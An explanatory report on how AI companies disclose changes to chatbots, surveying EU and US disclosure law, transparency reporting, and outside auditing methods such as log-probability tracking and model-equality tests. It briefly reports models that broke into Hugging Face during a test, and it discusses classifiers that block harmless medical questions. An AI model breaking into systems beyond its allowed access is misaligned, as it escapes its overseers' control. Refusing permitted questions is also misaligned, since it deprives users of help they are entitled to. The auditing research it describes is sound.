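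If a company changes a classifier's threshold mid-quarter, it should publish separate figures for before and after the change. Otherwise readers could mistake a drop in flags for a drop in dangerous requests. The company should also publish the date of the change and whether it made the classifier stricter or looser, but it can keep the threshold itself private. It can also merge very small categories so that nobody can identify the people in them.

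Corrected figures, like corrected change notices, should appear beside the originals. If a company finds in October that its July report left out business accounts, the July page should show both totals and the reason for the difference. Researchers who used the first total can then check whether their conclusions still hold, as Allen and colleagues did.

All this costs money, and a small developer may not be able to produce every column. Classifier flags and model names are a sensible place to start because the system already records them. The developer can estimate errors for the most sensitive subjects first. It should mark unmeasured cells "not measured", because readers may take a blank for a zero.

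### The 2024 proposal and current AI reports

Bommasani and colleagues proposed regular reports for AI models in February 2024, hoping to establish the practice before the industry had its own scandals. They drew six principles from social media. The better platform reports already follow three of them: they put information in one place, structure it clearly, and supply context. But platforms generally choose what to include, use different formats, and don't explain their calculations. The other three principles would have outsiders choose the contents, every developer use the same format, and each figure come with its method. A company that withheld something would leave the field in place and, where possible, give its reason.

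The proposal's 100 indicators cover the resources behind a model, the model itself, and its use. Some concern moderation, such as how often users break the rules, how accurately the developer detects this, and whether users can appeal. The paper also warns against treating detected violations as the total and recommends random samples to estimate the rest, which would prevent part of the "109,400" mistake. The researchers looked for real examples to fill in their template, but for 18 of the indicators, no major developer had disclosed anything that qualified.

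This design's weakness for attribution is that each report covers a model or a family of models. The reports have no obvious place for a classifier that changes in August while the weights stay the same, or for a router that moves conversations between two models. Adding the layers as rows would solve most of this problem. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took a first step by publishing reports that developers had checked, which it called rudimentary. It also recommended that developers adopt the platforms' established procedures for explaining account restrictions and handling appeals.

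By 2025, Anthropic was publishing half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals, and OpenAI was publishing counts of government requests for data and of its reports about child safety. Like the platforms' early reports, these cover accounts and authorities but contain little about ordinary answers. The 2026 figures that come closest to measuring a layer's effect on answers are scattered among announcements, help pages and system cards. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 include the share of sessions with a fallback, the share of traffic that the hidden safeguard would have affected, the fall in biology fallbacks after an update, and the share of attempts at one hacking technique that a new classifier blocks. The denominators differ, so readers can't combine these figures, and none gives the share of flagged requests that were harmless.

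Anthropic already has most of what it would need for a proper table, but it is less certain that Anthropic or any other company would keep publishing one. Bommasani and colleagues note that new voluntary reporting by major platforms fell steeply after 2021 and that X stopped updating its transparency site, much as xAI later stopped updating its public prompts.

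## What the law requires companies to tell users

Several laws in Europe and the United States now require AI companies to disclose something about their products. A company can stop publishing a voluntary report, but it can be fined or sued if it doesn't make the disclosures these laws require. As of December 2026, though, most of the detail goes to regulators and business customers. The two European laws that come closest to giving ordinary users an explanation predate ChatGPT, and it isn't always clear how they apply to a chatbot.

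### Does a chatbot owe its users a statement of reasons?

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a user a statement of reasons when they restrict something because the user's information is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include hiding or demoting a post, suspending an account, and withdrawing part of the service. The statement must be "clear and specific" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*) and cover what the service did and for how long, the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule at issue, and how to challenge the decision. The duty has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to other hosting services since February 2024.

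A statement like that would give the pharmacology student almost everything she needs when a classifier blocks her question. Anthropic probably doesn't owe her one, because Article 17 is about information that the user provided, and the company's model writes the chatbot's answers. She could argue that her question is information she provided, and that blocking it withdraws part of the service. Anthropic could reply that a flag isn't a finding that she broke the terms, since the company knowingly blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Users have a stronger case if a company suspends their account over their messages, or removes a custom chatbot they built and published in its store. Article 17 doesn't cover retraining or a general prompt edit, because neither responds to anything a particular user provided.

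On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the EU classifies as a search engine, as Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* puts the threshold for the stricter rules at 45 million monthly users. It gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing the risks its systems pose to elections, minors and users' well-being. None of these duties requires OpenAI to explain a blocked answer to the user who asked the question.

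Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its European users. Many chats never search the web, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. If it does, the risk assessment could cover the prompts, classifiers and weights behind ordinary answers. The Commission and auditors would be the main readers of that assessment.

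### The case of the missing account

The Dutch ruling against X shows what Article 17 can do where it clearly applies. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic with a paid account, criticized a proposed EU law against child abuse material. X's automated system took one of his posts for possible abuse material and restricted his whole account. Other users couldn't find his posts by searching, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines. X didn't tell him about the restriction. He learned of it from other users, wrote to the company and received an automatic reply. X's representative explained the restriction in January 2024.

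The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found in July that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA. The automatic reply didn't mention any restriction, and even the January letter left out how to challenge it. X argued that it couldn't be expected to send such explanations at its scale, but the court replied that the DSA demands more of large platforms. Leerssen (2024) adds in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that a platform must send the statement of reasons without waiting for the user to ask, and that Article 17 has only narrow exceptions.

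The court declared that X had breached its contract with Mekić, ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, and awarded him $1.87, about six days of his monthly fee. It did not formally declare that X had broken the DSA, because by then Mekić knew the reason for the restriction and hadn't claimed any harm from X's silence.

The contract ruling may be more useful to chatbot subscribers than the finding on Article 17, because it doesn't depend on what counts as hosting. X's terms allowed it to change or stop paid features at any time, with or without notice. The court held that these terms were unfair to consumers and that X couldn't rely on them. An AI company with similar terms could face the same argument from a European subscriber who has lost a feature. But a single judge decided the case as a small claim, and X complained that the procedure allowed no appeal. Other courts don't have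 to follow the ruling.

Mekić could also prove that something had happened. Leerssen warns that subtler demotions are harder to prove. Weakened chatbot answers are harder to prove too. Data protection law may help users get evidence. In a separate case, the court ordered X to give Mekić information about how it had processed his data, with a €4,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Leiden University (2025). A record that a classifier flagged someone's message is probably personal data too, so European chatbot users could ask for it, though they would first have to suspect that their message had been flagged.

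### Notice of a change, or a way out

Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies to digital services that companies supply to consumers over time, including chatbot subscriptions. EU countries have had to apply the directive through their own national laws since January 1, 2022, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Content [EU]*. If a company changes a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, it must clearly inform the consumer and can't charge extra for the change. Its contract must also allow the change and give a valid reason for it.

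If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must send notice reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then leave free of charge within 30 days. The company can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

The directive regulates the service, not the model, so the wording of Article 19 doesn't limit it to particular layers. A company could have to announce a retrained model, a shorter default thinking time or a new filter. Businesses that use a model through an API don't get this protection and have to rely on their contracts.

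It is less clear which changes count as keeping the service as promised. Repairing the bug that made Claude Code forgetful surely does. A company might say the same of a stricter biology filter because customers expect a safe product, but a toxicologist would call it a new restriction. Whether harm is more than minor is also hard to judge when a product's answers vary by chance. The test is objective and depends on the nature of the service and what is normal for similar ones, so one disappointed user's impression isn't enough. The 3 percent drop from Claude Code's length limit might well be too small. OpenAI's cut in thinking time in January 2026 is more likely to qualify, but the part that affected subscribers who had chosen Extended thinking was an accident, so OpenAI couldn't have announced it in advance. Those subscribers would have had to argue instead that the service fell short of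 what OpenAI had promised.

A company could comply with Article 19 without telling users which layer changed. The advance notice has to describe the "features and time of the modification", and a company could argue that "answers will be shorter from May 1" is enough. The option of keeping the old service also works better for some layers than others. A company can keep offering an old model after a retraining, but if a new classifier screens every model it offers, subscribers have no unchanged version to choose.

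### What the EU's AI Office receives

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This duty doesn't include telling users which model is answering or what has changed recently.

Companies that make general-purpose models must disclose much more, but to businesses and regulators instead of users. They must keep documentation of each model up to date and give the relevant parts to businesses that build on it. The Code of Practice spells out this duty in a commitment summarized in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is entitled to this information, but its customers aren't. The rules on models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year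 later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model powerful enough to pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The report specifies how the company intends the model to behave. It covers the model's principles, how the model should resolve conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

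A company may use different prompts in different products. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that it should submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model, including its website, mobile apps and API. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told it to take a nonpartisan view of loaded political questions, but its API prompt didn't. A regulator who saw only the API prompt would have missed an instruction that could reduce manipulation. Chan doesn't think the Code generally covers prompts written by other developers, because the model's maker can't foresee them. Chan's reading is sensible, but the AI Office doesn't have to adopt it.

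Chan also notes that the submitted prompts have to match those in use, and that routine or unauthorized edits could make them differ. He suggests that the AI Office ask whether the submitted prompts are current and compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted. Given the Grok failure of July 2025, the Office would be sensible to ask for the finished text that reaches the model as well as the templates.

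The Code also requires something close to a change log. A company has to update its report when a change seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. More post-training or new tools might do this. If the change is deliberate, the company has to finish the update before releasing it. Each update includes a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report changed, and the AI Office normally receives it within five business days. For its most capable models, a company also has to update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed or another exception applies.

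Because the updates are about risk, a company is more likely to have to submit one when it loosens a classifier than when it tightens one. A company that starts blocking twice as many harmless medical questions has probably not made its model more dangerous. It may not have to tell the AI Office until the next regular update, if at all, even though this is the change that matters to the people whose questions it blocks.

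### What federal agencies can ask vendors

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office, OMB, explained how to apply the order that December in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum binds agencies, which pass its requirements on to vendors through contracts.

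Every agency that buys a language model must ask the vendor for the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report answers that break the neutrality or truthfulness rules. A vendor can supply all of these without revealing its system prompt.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional list includes system prompts, the types of output that safety filters restrict, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. A reseller may also have to disclose classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning or filters that it added to someone else's model. This list names more layers than any of the European rules, and it allows for different companies controlling them. In a footnote, the memorandum also advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. It discourages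 agencies from demanding the model's weights.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It applies fully to new contracts but to older ones only "to the extent practicable". Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The disclosures go to the agency, which doesn't have to pass them on to its employees or the public.

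One sentence in the order does concern users. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor whose system prompt favors one side might therefore comply by showing it to users. The order doesn't specify whether a page on the vendor's website would be accessible enough.

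### California, New York and modified models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Unlike the memorandum, it requires companies to publish information. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must publish a report, which can be a system card, with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

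The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large new round of post-training would probably qualify. A prompt edit or a new classifier probably wouldn't, because neither changes the model itself. Adding an adapter seems to modify the model, but a company could argue that a small one for a single topic isn't substantial. When the duty applies, the developer has to describe the new version but doesn't have to list how its answers differ from the last version's.

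SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply if a company exaggerated how well its biology classifier works, but not if it gave a false reason for ChatGPT's change of tone.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers have since amended it to follow California's law closely, so it is unlikely to give users much more information about changes to a model. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours in most cases, compared with 15 days in California.

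### When silence becomes deception

US consumer protection law doesn't require companies to announce product changes. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and states have similar bans. In 2014, the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the connections of customers who had bought "unlimited" data plans. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million and to disclose such limits prominently. EU law also prohibits misleading omissions.

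These rules can apply to any layer, because they depend on whether a company supplied what it led customers to expect. Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 would have been a test case. A regulator could argue that a passage in a long system card is no substitute for a clear notice. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the safeguard on the day of release and that it affected too few requests to change anyone's decision to subscribe. That reply would be weaker if the customer were an organization that triggered the safeguard every day.

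Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less. A company that promises never to weaken answers can face legal action if it breaks that promise, so making no promise carries less legal risk.

### Three changes to one chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot subscription to consumers in Germany and California, and also to a US federal agency. It has signed the EU Code, and its model is large enough for SB 53. In one month, it makes three changes:

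- It retrains the model without changing its name, and the new version writes noticeably worse legal letters.
- It edits the system prompt to make answers half as long.
- It tightens a classifier, which then blocks twice as many harmless questions about drug doses.

In the table, "probably", "doubtful" and "arguable" mark points of interpretation. The other entries follow fairly directly from the wording of the rules.

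| Duty, and who gets the information | In force in December 2026 | Retrained model | Prompt edit | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17: the affected user | Yes | None | None | Doubtful, unless the company treats a question as a breach of its terms |
| Directive 2019/770, Article 19: the consumer | Yes | Notice, and probably a right to leave | Notice, and a right to leave if the harm is more than minor | Notice, unless the filter counts as keeping the service as promised. Right to leave arguable. |
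| AI Act, duty to identify a chatbot as AI: the user | Yes | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| AI Act, model documentation: business customers, and the AI Office on request | Yes | Updated documentation | Probably none | Probably none |
| EU Code of Practice: the AI Office | Yes, for signatories | Updated report before release, if the change seriously affects the risk case | New prompt in the report, but the deadline is arguable | Probably nothing until the next regular update |
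| M-26-04: the federal agency | Yes, through contracts | Only if the contract requires updates | Only if the contract requires updates | Only if the contract requires updates |
| SB 53: the public | Yes | New report if the modification is "substantial" | Probably none | Probably none |
| RAISE Act: the public | No, from January 1, 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably none | Probably none |
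| US deception law: nobody automatically | Yes | No notice, but the company may have to correct old claims about quality | The same, for claims about detailed answers | The same, for claims about medical help |

Article 19 is the only rule in the table that could require the company to tell its German subscribers about all three changes. None of the rules clearly entitles the Californian subscriber to a personal notice of any of the changes. She might find a new system card after the retraining if she looked for one.

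### Informing the regulator and informing the user

There are good reasons to send some information only to regulators. The AI Office can examine a classifier's weaknesses without revealing them to attackers, and it has investigative powers that subscribers lack. But regulators are told about changes so they can judge whether a model is dangerous. A prompt edit that shortens every answer may be irrelevant to that judgment and still waste a day of a developer's time.

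Regulators may also learn of incidents late. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to Gao.

Gao also describes a tool anyone can use to report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office. It won't help much with attribution, because a company that changes a chatbot's tone without telling its users hasn't necessarily breached the Act. Signatories of the Code already have to write a dated explanation whenever they update a model's report. They could publish the parts that don't reveal security details or trade secrets, but the Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

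## Checking a company's account from outside

The AI Office can demand documents from a company, but almost everyone else has to work out from the system's answers whether its behavior changed and which layer changed it. Testers can now detect changes for as little as 14 cents a year per model, but finding which layer caused them is much harder.

### Lost ability or changed habits

Many ChatGPT users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse by the time *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, one test consisted of 500 questions like "Is 17077 prime?" The June version did far worse on them, and some news reports said ChatGPT was getting stupider.

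The original test used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". Both were mostly guessing, and the March version did better on the original test because its usual guess was correct for every number. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behavior, what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change behavior a lot while leaving capability much the same, and many readers had mistaken a change in behavior for a change in capability. The original coding test had a similar flaw, since it failed the June version for adding text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

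Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor had found both versions equally bad, but they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded the easy ones by leaving out any number with a factor below 30.

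The March version did well on the easier set when it wrote out its steps. The June version skipped them, although the prompt asked for them, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to write out steps, the March version scored only 59.6 percent, so most of the June version's drop could come from ignoring that instruction. Developers who relied on step-by-step prompts still got worse results, whatever the model could do with a different prompt. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very difficult to call either model better or worse in general.

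The researchers knew they were comparing two versions of the model only because OpenAI offered both under dated names. They couldn't have ruled out a new default prompt from the scores alone.

### Asking the same question every day

The simplest outside test is to choose a set of prompts before anything goes wrong, send them regularly with the same settings, and save the answers. With only 50 questions, a score near 80 percent can easily differ by up to about 16 points between two days by chance, and larger sets cost more. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

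*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets much more information from a much smaller request. The researchers send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers average them over many requests. They measure how far each token's average has moved since an earlier period and average those changes across tokens. To check whether chance could explain the result, they shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times and count how often the shuffled data show a change at least as large.

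In experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a leading method that compares whole passages of text. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

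Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. The researchers look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the weights can put one token ahead, and the model then gives it every time. The researchers send five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving three identical replies to one prompt, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so for all five.

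Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Checking an endpoint hourly for a year this way would cost $0.52. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The outside test detected the change, and the changelog identified the router as the layer responsible.

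Neither method can distinguish new weights from a new prompt or new hardware. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and argues that companies should disclose any systematic change, whatever its source. Both methods can also miss changes that matter for attribution. Lightly trained adapters were the hardest modification to detect from log probabilities, because they change the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. A safeguard that acts only on certain subjects would presumably not change the reply to "x".

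### Comparing the app with the API

The API doesn't use the app's system prompt, harness or default settings, so sending the same questions through the app and the API can help narrow down the cause of a change in behavior.

An AI system can perform much worse in its app than through the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on nine benchmarks, and every system had a lower average score in the app, by 3.4 percent overall. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 percent lower in the app on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Across the same nine benchmarks, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 percent in the API, so switching from the API to the app can affect scores as much as switching model versions.

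Whether the app is more cautious than the API depends on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the app as in the API, and it showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior in the API. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and reversed.

A single comparison shows that the app and the API differ, but not when they began to. Repeating it can show which one changed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 in the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round, it still scored about 75 in the API, but its web scores had fallen to zeros, leaving an average gap of 69.5 points. Since the API score had hardly changed, the cause was probably something only the web version used, such as a prompt or a filter. Outsiders also couldn't rule out that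 xAI had used different weights under the same name on the web.

Regular tests of this kind would have been useful in spring 2026. The three changes behind Claude Code's decline did not affect the API, as The Decoder noted. Someone who ran the same tasks in both Claude Code and the API, with the effort level fixed in the API, could therefore have suspected the harness or its settings weeks before the company's report.

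### DeepSeek R1 with and without the company's software

When a company publishes a model's weights, testers can run the model without the company's software. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and people soon disagreed about where the model's political censorship came from.

Fortune (2025) reported that in DeepSeek's own app, R1 would write paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang, which were then abruptly replaced with a suggestion to talk about something else. The model had evidently written the answer, so a separate filter must have removed it. Fortune also found the censorship far less consistent in smaller versions of R1 that people ran on their own computers. Observations like these encouraged the idea that the censorship existed only in the service.

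However, *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in locally run R1 too. When asked about certain topics in Chinese politics, the model skipped the reasoning it normally writes first and either refused or gave a stock answer praising China. DeepSeek's servers weren't involved, so the most likely cause was the weights. Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that WIRED had found censorship at both levels. In WIRED's test, a local model's visible reasoning included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution.

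The findings conflict partly because people tested different things. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so many people who ran "R1" at home were using a distillation, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. A frank answer from a distillation doesn't show that R1's own weights are uncensored. Overall, the evidence suggests that there is both a filter in the service and a tendency to refuse in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have since reduced R1's refusals by fine-tuning it on factual answers to the suppressed questions. That would be hard to explain if the weights had no such tendency.

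*Six misconceptions* calls the boundary between weights and filters "empirically opaque" in closed models. This is too pessimistic about Anthropic's API, which returns a code whenever a classifier refuses a request, but it fairly describes most chat apps. Outsiders can still draw some conclusions from which answers changed and which didn't.

| What outsiders observe | Most likely layer | What else could explain it |
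|---|---|---|
| The app changes, but a pinned version in the API doesn't | System prompt, harness or the app's default settings | Different weights behind the same name |
| The app and the API change on the same day | Weights or servers | A classifier that both use |
| An answer appears and then vanishes | Output classifier | A fault in the app |
| One hosting company's copy changes and others don't | That company's servers, prompt or quantization | A different model under the same name |
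| Only long or resumed sessions get worse | Harness | Harder work in those sessions |
| Downloaded weights refuse as well | Weights | A prompt in the user's own software |

### Is this the model on the label?

Many companies sell access to the same open models, and customers can't see whether a company has quantized its copy or swapped in a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks this by comparing a company's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the weights.

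They collect about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Let *A* be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, *B* for two answers from the company, and *C* for one of each. The test statistic is

*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If both sources run the same model, *A*, *B* and *C* should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. If *A* and *B* are both 12 but *C* is 10, the statistic is 4, because answers are more similar within each source than between the two. Shuffling the labels, as in the log probability test, shows whether chance could produce a value that large.

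The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

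A company that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced 20 percent of a model's answers with those of a quantized copy, and the same test did no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help either, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. Comparing outputs with a local copy can also raise suspicion about honest companies. When the researchers chose the likeliest token every time, which should remove randomness, no service's output matched their local copy's exactly.

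*API-TAIL* (October 2026) deals with both problems. The tester uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is. Unusual settings or a default prompt tend to make all of a company's answers more or less surprising, so the method first finds the temperature that best accounts for the overall shift. It then counts the answers that still look odd. If there are too many, the company is probably mixing in another model. This is a modest step toward attribution because it separates a change of settings from a change of model.

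With 200 requests and 10 percent of answers replaced, *API-TAIL* caught the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Two older methods, including Gao and colleagues' test, caught no swaps under comparable conditions. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees, and no honest endpoint triggered a false alarm more than 6.9 percent of the time. But when one older model of the same size and family supplied 10 percent of the answers under typical user settings, *API-TAIL* never caught it, even with 400 requests.

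Unofficial resellers seem to substitute a different model for the advertised one fairly often. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared answers from 24 reseller endpoints with known models' "fingerprints", and 11 endpoints didn't match the model they advertised. One that advertised GPT-4o-mini behaved more like a small Qwen model. This is poor evidence about the big labs' own services, because the labs control the models they sell and have more to lose.

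*API-TAIL* and the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both need a local copy of the model, so neither works on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Outsiders can still use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones, or with answers from the same model on another company's cloud. They would learn whether the two sets differ, but not which came from the model the company advertised.

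### What one user's logs revealed about Claude Code

In April 2026, a Claude Code user published a far more detailed audit than most outsiders could manage. Press reports attribute it to Stella Laurenzo, who posted it as a GitHub issue. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same figures in full and notes that Claude produced the analysis from the user's logs. The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file, between January 30 and April 1.

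The best evidence in the audit is a count of what Claude did, which doesn't depend on the user's mood. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and 23. Over the same period, the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent.

The audit next addressed the cause of the decline in quality. Between March 5 and 12, Claude's reasoning text disappeared from the logs. Each block of reasoning still had a signature, and in 7,146 older blocks the signature's length had correlated closely with the length of the text. From this, the audit estimated that the typical length of reasoning had fallen by 67 percent by late February and by about three-quarters in early March. It concluded that Claude was thinking less, and that hiding the reasoning had coincided "precisely" with the decline.

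| The audit's inference | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less | Largely consistent. The company lowered the default effort on March 4. |
| The decline coincided with the hiding of the reasoning | Hiding it changed only the display |
| Reasoning seemed to vary with the load on the servers | The company denied that computing limits were behind the changed default |
| No separate finding | A bug deleted old reasoning in some sessions from March 26 |
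| Outside the audit's dates | A prompt edit limited the length of answers from April 16 |

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called the hiding "a UI-only change" in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the audit. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports the denial about computing limits.

The dates don't fit Anthropic's account perfectly. In the user's logs, Claude was already reading much less by mid-February, at least two weeks before the first of the company's three changes. According to Fortune (2026), Cherny said that Claude Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, letting the model decide how long to reason. That timing fits the logs better, but adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's report. The report also doesn't address a complaint, noted by InfoQ, about Claude Code delegating tasks to the cheaper Haiku model.

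The user's own work had changed too. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, the user was running five to ten or more across ten projects. Agents working unsupervised on unfamiliar code might well read less and make more mistakes even if nobody had changed Claude. The good period was also short, with about 1,200 edits compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. The analysis also has slips, such as giving 5 p.m. as the hour with the least reasoning when its own table has lower figures for 7 p.m. and 9 p.m.

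Even so, the audit was right that Claude was working differently, and its suspicion of reduced reasoning was close to one of the causes Anthropic later confirmed. It was probably wrong to blame the hidden text, which would have made the reduction harder to see without causing it. The user couldn't check Cherny's explanation because the reasoning was no longer visible. The audit sensibly suggests reporting the number of reasoning tokens with each API response, even when the text stays hidden.

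### Looking for an intervention that almost never happens

The audit could detect a change that affected thousands of ordinary edits. An intervention like Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which Anthropic expected to affect 0.03 percent of traffic, is much harder to find. If a tester sends *n* random prompts from ordinary traffic, the chance that at least one triggers the safeguard is

1 − 0.9997*ⁿ*

The chance that a sample of *n* answers includes at least one weakened answer reaches 95 percent when *n* is about 10,000. The tester would then expect about three weakened answers but wouldn't know which ones they were. If the model normally fails 20 percent of such tasks, the sample would also contain about 2,000 ordinary failures.

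Comparing averages is impractical. If the safeguard cuts the success rate on affected tasks from 80 to 60 percent, the average over all traffic falls by 0.006 percentage points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting that drop takes about 700 million prompts with the safeguard and as many without it.

Testing the right subject makes the problem manageable. If half of a tester's prompts trigger the safeguard, the average falls from 80 to 70 percent, and about 300 prompts on each side are enough to detect the drop. But the tester has to know which subject to test, and the June system card identified it. The tester also needs unweakened answers for comparison, either saved before the safeguard began or taken from a second configuration with the same weights, provided the company hadn't applied the safeguard to both.

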